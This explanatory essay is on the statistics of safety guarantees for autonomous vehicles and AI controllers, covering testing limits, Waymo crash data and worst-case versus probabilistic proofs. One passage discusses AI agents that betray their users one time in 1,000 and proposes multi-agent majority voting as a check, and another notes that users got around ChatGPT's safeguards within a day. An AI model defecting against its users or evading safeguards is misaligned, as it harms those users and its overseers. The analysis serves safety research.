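A single vehicle running day and night would need about 525,000 years to complete 4.6 billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 525 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and concluded that testing could not establish failure rates as low as those required of life-critical systems.

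Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. Suppose the observer starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees h hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

h / (h + t)

After 10,000 clean hours, there is only an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure.

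Kalra and Paddock applied the testing argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing roughly 96 deaths.

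### Independent backups

Engineers can avoid testing directly for a very low failure rate if the failure requires two more common failures to coincide. Suppose a crash happens only if two perception systems miss the same obstacle, and each misses one in 3,000 missions. If the misses are independent, both systems fail together in one mission in nine million. About 16,000 missions without a miss by either system would show with 99% confidence that both miss rates are at most one in 3,000. Testing the pair directly to the same confidence would take 41 million missions.

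This reduction in testing depends on the two failing independently. Even a rare shared cause would make the pair fail far more often than calculated, as with the redundant systems described earlier. Ruling out such a cause by testing would take the same 41 million missions. Butler and Finelli made this objection to backup software, and nobody has found a purely statistical answer to it.

Independence therefore has to come from the design. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method if the system's architecture shows that the individual weaknesses are sufficiently independent. A camera and a radar, for example, rely on different physics, so low sun may blind the camera without affecting the radar. Two networks trained on the same images offer much less protection.

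### Evidence from before the test

Engineers need less testing if they already have good reason to trust the system. Suppose their earlier evidence is worth H hours of operation without a failure. They can then be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour if H plus the hours of failure-free testing comes to 4.6 billion. A test of 10,000 hours contributes about 0.0002% of that total, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence.

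The FAA accepts an older system's service experience as evidence for a new one when the two are very similar in both design and operating conditions. Such similarity is hard to argue for a retrained neural network, because it may behave differently from its predecessor on rare inputs even if it has the same size and structure.

A worst-case proof is another kind of earlier evidence. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a proof's assumptions hold on real roads, in which case the vehicle cannot fail. If the assumptions don't hold, its failure probability p could be anything. After N independent missions without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is at most

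(0.01 / 0.99) × the largest possible value of p(1 − p)^N

The product is largest when p is about 1/N, because a much larger p would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much smaller p makes a failure on the next mission unlikely. For N = 10,000, the proof and the test together give a bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 270 times lower than the 10⁻⁴ that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives from the test alone. But the 99% is a judgement that no test has confirmed, and the bound weakens over longer periods, reaching 0.25% for the next 10,000 missions together.

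### Accelerated testing

Simulation can produce more driving than any fleet. In one approach that Ciuffo and colleagues describe, engineers simulate many variations of each scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs:

deaths per hour = sum over scenarios of (occurrences per hour × expected deaths per occurrence)

Engineers can also replay complete recorded trips with the current software. Both this method and scenario-based testing need far less time than road tests, but scenario-based testing depends on a complete list of scenarios and correct frequencies. If the engineers overlook a situation that arises once in 10,000 hours and causes one death in every 100 occurrences, their estimate omits 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which is ten times the EU's indicative limit.

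Ciuffo and colleagues warn that adding up the remaining risks can mislead, because these risks tend to arise in rare conditions. The union bound is still valid, but only if the list of risks is complete and each estimate is at least as high as the true risk. Estimates based on few observations are often too low.

### What driverless fleets have shown

The largest public record comes from Waymo, a passenger service that reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. If crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 185 is 159 to 214, or 0.59 to 0.79 per million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference.

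An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, and the same calculation gives an interval of 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles, which is well below the human rate even at its upper end.

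There is less evidence on severe crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that, at more than 4 million miles a week, it prevents one such crash every eight days. Together, the two figures imply roughly three severe crashes where human drivers would have had about 60. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 86% to 99%.

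Results for single cities can be much weaker. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Atlanta, and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Injuries per mile may be lower partly because an empty car has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Empty miles also increase the distance driven for each passenger trip, and so the number of crashes per trip.

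Waymo's mileage is now almost equal to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, the fleet has driven about 14 million hours, less than a third of the 46 million needed to demonstrate the EU's indicative rate with 99% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet could reach 46 million hours in about three more years, provided that nobody died in a crash involving its cars. At the same pace, reaching aviation's 4.6 billion hours would take more than 400 years.

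In-service monitoring, which the EU and UN rules both require, can reveal a large deterioration quickly. If a software update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers, severe crashes would rise from about one every five months to nearly one a week. A small deterioration in a very low rate is much harder to detect. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet of this size would have about one death a year, and engineers would need several years of data to notice that the rate had doubled. By then they would probably have replaced the software many times, so the data would come from a mixture of controllers instead of the one on the road.

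## Arguments for and against accepting the remaining risk

Engineers can lower the delivery vehicle's failure probability, but rarely to zero, and no formula can determine whether anyone should run it at the remaining rate. The dispute is partly ethical, but it is also technical, because a controller with a worst-case safety proof may be riskier than it appears.

### Zero risk is out of reach

No controller can give a worst-case guarantee under unbounded noise, so an operator who insists on one cannot run the vehicle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) similarly settle for a high probability of safety because sensor noise, disturbances and gaps in engineers' knowledge of the machine are unavoidable.

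A critic can answer that the bell curve allows gusts of any strength but real wind does not, since no gust reaches the speed of sound. But no controller could keep a van in its lane under the strongest gust that is physically possible, so engineers have to prove safety up to some lower limit, which a real gust may exceed.

The argument also shows only that ε must be above zero, which is less than its supporters need, because a value as small as 10⁻⁹ would satisfy it. The operator could also leave the vehicle in the depot, although the parcels would then travel in vans with human drivers, who also crash. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, allows for this alternative. One of its example safety specifications is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

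### Caution has its own dangers

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, raises the concern that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

Suppose the delivery vehicle must never drive into a pedestrian, even one who steps out without warning at 5 km/h. The vehicle takes one time step, 0.1 seconds, to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian needs s seconds to reach its path, the vehicle must either pass within that time or be able to stop. At a speed of v metres per second, one of the two is always possible if

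0.1v + v²/12 ≤ v·s, which means v ≤ 12(s − 0.1)

The speed limit is 27 km/h when a pedestrian is one metre from the path and 5 km/h when the pedestrian is 30 centimetres from it. The vehicle would therefore slow to walking pace at every bus queue, and the drivers behind it would try to overtake.

A probabilistic rule permits higher speeds than a worst-case rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes a shield for automated valet parking that overrides the car only when the estimated risk of a collision passes a threshold. This avoids needless interventions, but the shield needs a more detailed model than a worst-case shield does. The model assumes that walking speeds follow a bell curve, with different speeds for adults, older people and children. If children run more often than the curve implies, the shield may act too late.

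Defenders of worst-case design reasonably reply that if moving very slowly causes crashes, the engineers failed to account for those crashes when they defined the safe set, and should redefine it. But sometimes no speed will then satisfy every requirement. The engineers then have to weigh one danger against another, and probabilities give them a way to do so.

*Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, because worst-case verification scales badly with system size. But engineers don't have to verify a large network if a small verified controller can overrule it.

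### Risks that people already accept

People cross bridges despite some risk of collapse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. That is less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, over 20,000 times lower than the delivery vehicle's budget. However, leaving a lane is usually far less serious than a bridge collapse.

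Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, compares AI with medicine in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Selling a drug without quantitative safety bounds is illegal, and Tegmark would apply the same rule to artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Regulators approve drugs that harm some patients, so the comparison supports stating and limiting a risk rather than requiring it to be zero.

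But a patient chooses to take a drug and hopes to benefit from it, while a pedestrian has no say in which cars drive past. Failure rates for bridges also come from records of collapses, whereas a new controller's rate is a forecast. Most bridges fail one at a time, but *Science of Safe AI* points out that a fleet of vehicles with the same faulty decision-making would do more harm than one bad driver.

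### The risk inside a proof

Every guarantee depends on assumptions. Let A be the event that all of them hold during a mission. A failed mission either satisfies A or doesn't, so

P(failure) = P(failure and A) + P(failure and not A)

The first term equals P(failure, given A) × P(A), which is at most P(failure, given A). The second is at most P(not A). Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(failure when the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail)

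A worst-case proof rules out failure while its assumptions hold, but it doesn't change the probability that they fail. Suppose the proof covers winds up to some limit, and one mission in 200 meets a stronger gust. The bound on the probability of failure is 0.005, five times the delivery vehicle's budget. A probabilistic guarantee with ε = 0.0005, whose assumptions fail in one mission in 5,000, gives a bound of 0.0007. The vehicle with the worst-case proof might survive most of the stronger gusts, but its bound counts every mission that meets one as a failure, because the proof doesn't cover those winds.

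A worst-case proof can also rest on weaker assumptions than a probabilistic one. If engineers assume a distribution that lies entirely inside the disturbance set D, they already assume that every disturbance stays in D. The worst-case proof needs only that assumption, so it still holds if the gusts are correlated. A bell curve has the advantage only for gusts outside D, because it assigns them a small probability, while the worst-case proof assumes they never occur.

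Engineers seldom measure the second term for either kind of guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that they know the limits of the disturbances and have a backup controller that keeps the machine within a set of states. The backup must do this whatever the sensor errors, yet they model these errors with a bell curve, which sets no limit on their size. A large enough error could make a linear backup steer the machine out of the set. This may be extremely unlikely, but the theorem doesn't include its probability.

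The operator could estimate how often an assumption fails by recording every violation. If the delivery vehicle completed 4,603 independent missions without meeting a gust outside D, the operator could be 99% confident that such gusts occur in at most one mission in 1,000. Testing directly for failures would take the same number of missions. The proof still helps because evidence about wind can come from decades of weather records and remains valid when engineers retrain the network, but no comparable records exist for how pedestrians behave around a new vehicle.

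The second term can also grow with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers T steps with a model that may be wrong with probability at most α at each step. The system is then safe with probability at least

(1 − α)^T

With α at one in a million, the probability of no error during the delivery vehicle's hour is 96.5%. Keeping the total probability of error within 0.001 requires an α of about one in 36 million, the same share that each step gets under a probabilistic guarantee. However, the operator counts an error in a fixed fact, such as the strength of the brakes, only once.

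Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can challenge explicit assumptions more easily, but each one still needs an estimated probability of being wrong before anyone can compare the total with a failure probability budget.

### Small risks that add up

A failure budget that looks small for one mission can still allow many failures across a fleet. If 1,000 delivery vehicles each complete ten missions a day, a failure probability of one in 1,000 per mission means an average of ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. To keep the chance of any failure in a year to 1%, each mission would need a failure probability ε of one in 365 million. The whole fleet would have to operate for about 460 years without a failure to demonstrate that with 99% confidence.

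Those who accept the risk usually reply that the benefits grow along with the number of failures. Ten failures in 10,000 deliveries are no worse per parcel than one in 1,000, and if human drivers would have had 15, the fleet has prevented five. This argument is convincing for minor damage such as scraped bumpers, but not for a disaster that must not happen even once or a defect that stops every vehicle at the same time.

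Dalrymple responded to a version of this objection in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried about AI agents that do ever longer tasks and betray their users one time in 1,000. Dalrymple proposed having many agents work together so that one defecting agent doesn't matter, ideally with between five and 31 centres of power that differ in their training and instructions. With five agents and majority voting, three would have to defect together, which happens about once in 100 million tasks if they act independently. As with backup systems in a vehicle, a shared flaw would make joint defection far more common.

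The 460-year calculation also supports the objection that nobody can check the bound at the level that matters. Supporters of acceptance can combine tests with evidence about the vehicle's design, but they must then defend the assumptions that link the two.

### Harm that money cannot repair

If a failure costs £10,000 and happens once in 1,000 missions, an operator can cover it by setting aside £10 per mission. This works because the losses are small, they are mostly independent, and money repairs the damage. The destruction of a town meets none of these conditions, and a death meets only the first two because money can't repair it.

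A company also has too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost more than the company is worth. If an accident would cost £100 billion and the company is worth £1 billion, it can lose only £1 billion, so it bears a hundredth of the expected loss. Compulsory insurance doesn't help if no insurer could pay the claim.

Those who would accept the risk anyway can point to aviation, where passengers board aircraft even though the designers allow for a tiny probability of an irreversible crash. A rule against every irreversible risk would ban flying and most medicine. This argument is sound when the probability is tiny and well supported. It is weaker for disasters that could end everything the operator or the town hoped to gain later, because the risk adds up over time. At one in 1,000 a year, it reaches 9.5% over a century.

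### Opponents who choose the disturbance

As the tests of the self-driving truck showed, a low failure probability under random noise gives no protection against an attacker. If one input in 1,000 makes the controller fail, someone trying inputs at random has a 99% chance of finding one within about 4,600 attempts. An attacker who can study the network may need far fewer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

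Some probabilities still hold under attack. If a depot gate opens with a random six-digit code and locks after three wrong guesses, an attacker has three chances in a million of getting in, however clever they are, because the defender picks the code at random and keeps it secret. Random wind or sensor noise gives no such protection once the attacker can replace it.

A worst-case proof also does not stop an attacker who breaks its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. The proof does narrow the attacker's search to things the engineers left out of the model.

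### Who chooses and who bears the risk

The delivery vehicle's operator chose ε = 0.001 and collects the revenue, while people on the pavement bear most of the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set its risk criteria by collective deliberation. Ammann's programme also funds research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

A fair vote could still have an unfair result if residents of a town approved a low average failure rate and all the failures happened on one street, such as the one with the wet ramp. A separate limit for each street would prevent this. Worst-case guarantees can be unfair too, because someone has to choose D, the set of disturbances they cover. If D includes adults who step into the road but not children who run into it, the engineers have decided that the proof will cover the adults but not the children.

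### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to 10 and require at least level 8. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero counts as a special case.

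Critics have concentrated on absolute safety guarantees. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers could hardly collect accurate enough data on starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proofs some advocates want would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

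These objections also apply to probabilistic bounds. A valid claim that a new molecule has at most a 1% chance of being toxic still requires knowledge of how it acts in the body. A 1% bound would also often be too weak to be useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that approves a DNA sequence for synthesis only if the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. If the system had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous sequence, someone who submitted 100 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

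Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to handle incomplete knowledge. The guarantee can include the probability that the model is wrong, or the model can represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that covers each one. The second method is worst-case reasoning, and a set broad enough to include what people actually do may leave the machine with nothing useful to do.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreeing with most of its specific points but rejecting its conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. The first expectation is a reason to want strong guarantees, but not evidence that they are possible. The second has held up well. ARIA, the British agency that funds Ammann's programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded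 AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected, so it no longer needed to pay for specialised AI systems to use its verification tools. Better provers make proofs easier to produce, but they don't by themselves show that a proof's assumptions hold on a real road.

The programme first concentrated on controlling physical systems, but has since moved towards problems where the assumptions are easier to check. The 2025 announcement added software and hardware, and proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Ammann's plan begins with cybersecurity and leaves vehicles, power grids and medical devices for later. Ammann also acknowledges that as proofs get larger, trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must still review.

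Under the programme's plan, a powerful AI works inside a sealed environment and produces software or small neural networks with proofs attached, and people deploy only those products. Dalrymple, who has left the programme, told The Cognitive Revolution that it never aimed to prove the AI itself safe. Absolute guarantees are most plausible for these products, because a program's specification can refer to its inputs and outputs without describing the physical world. The original plan also included the hope of broad agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

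### Hard limits, budgets and a verified fallback

An operator can combine different kinds of guarantee. The most serious failures can have hard limits, less serious ones can have failure budgets, and a verified fallback can take over when the learned controller is at risk of failing.

Engineers can guarantee some hard limits without analysing the neural network. If a mechanical governor keeps the delivery vehicle below 10 km/h near a school, they can treat the network's speed command as a disturbance and prove that no command makes the vehicle exceed the limit. If the brakes have a separate trigger that works, the vehicle stops within a metre at that speed, compared with 6.6 metres at 30 km/h.

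*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a fuller design for a driverless car. The main system follows a ranked set of driving rules. A monitor checks whether the model's assumptions, such as those about weather and other traffic, still hold. If they don't, a backup takes over and follows a shorter list of essential requirements. The backup relies on weaker assumptions, so its second term in the inequality is smaller. It also has to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

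Goodall and Belardinelli's method divides a failure budget between a learned controller and a backup, much as their RECREG does. The machine starts inside a set of states that it never leaves under the backup's control. The software accepts the learned controller's input only if the backup could then bring the machine safely back to that set within N steps, with probability at least 1 − δ_t. It calculates this probability with a model learned from earlier runs. The method had no safety violations in simulated tests, but its stated probability is approximate because the software replaces each predicted distribution with a bell curve.

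A fallback can also make the budget easier to test. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network needs rescuing in at most one mission in 100, and the monitor and backup together fail in at most one rescue in ten. Then

P(failure) ≤ 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of missions need a rescue takes 459 missions without one. Showing with the same confidence that at most 10% of rescues fail takes 44 successful rescues in staged emergencies. Together, these tests give 98% confidence that at most 0.1% of missions fail, while 4,603 full missions without a failure would give 99%. The calculation doesn't assume that needing a rescue and the rescue failing are independent, because the second rate covers only missions that need a rescue. But the staged emergencies must resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for emergencies nobody has thought of.

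### Three cases

Accepting a stated risk might be reasonable under six conditions drawn from the arguments. The table applies these conditions to a warehouse robot behind a fence, a driverless car, and a learned controller for a chemical reactor beside a town.

| Condition | Warehouse robot | Driverless car | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money can repair the harm | Yes | Not deaths or serious injuries | No |
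| Total exposure is small | No, but each failure is cheap | No, with a large fleet | No, it runs for decades |
| No adversary | Probably, on a closed network | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Tests can check the tail | Yes, at one failure in 1,000 hours | For common crashes only | No |
| The mission has an end | No | Yes, for each trip | No |
| A safe fallback exists | It can stop | It can pull over, but not instantly | An independent shutdown system |

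The warehouse robot fails two conditions, but accepting its risk is still sensible. If 200 robots each work 20 hours a day and fail once in 1,000 hours, the company has four failures a day. At £500 each, they cost £2,000 a day, which the company can compare with its savings. The fleet completes 4,603 hours in just over a day, but a test should last weeks because the robots share the same software and floor. The lack of a final step matters little when stopping is always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying systems for a limited period and renewing the certificate, which gives an endless job an artificial end. The argument for accepting the risk changes if a person walks through the gate, so the robots need a hard limit that stops them whenever the gate opens.

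Although each trip in a driverless car is finite, the risk accumulates over millions of trips. Fatal failures are also too rare for direct testing to measure their rate. The best argument for accepting the risk is that people on the road already face human drivers, and the records of driverless fleets show fewer crashes with injuries. That argument applies to ordinary crashes, but not to an attacker who takes control of 10,000 cars or a defect in the latest update. The remote connection therefore needs a worst-case defence, and new software still needs a gradual release.

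The reactor meets only the last condition, so the case for accepting its risk depends on the fallback. Suppose the network pushes the reactor to its pressure limit once a year, and a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance of a disaster over 40 years is then about 0.4%, which the town might well refuse. If a better network reached the limit only once a century, the chance would be 0.004%. Engineers can estimate how often the network triggers a shutdown within a few years of operation, and they can test the shutdown system separately, as long as nothing that misleads the network also disables the shutdown system. Without such a system, the town would have to rely on the network's own failure probability, which would need to be too low for any test to confirm.
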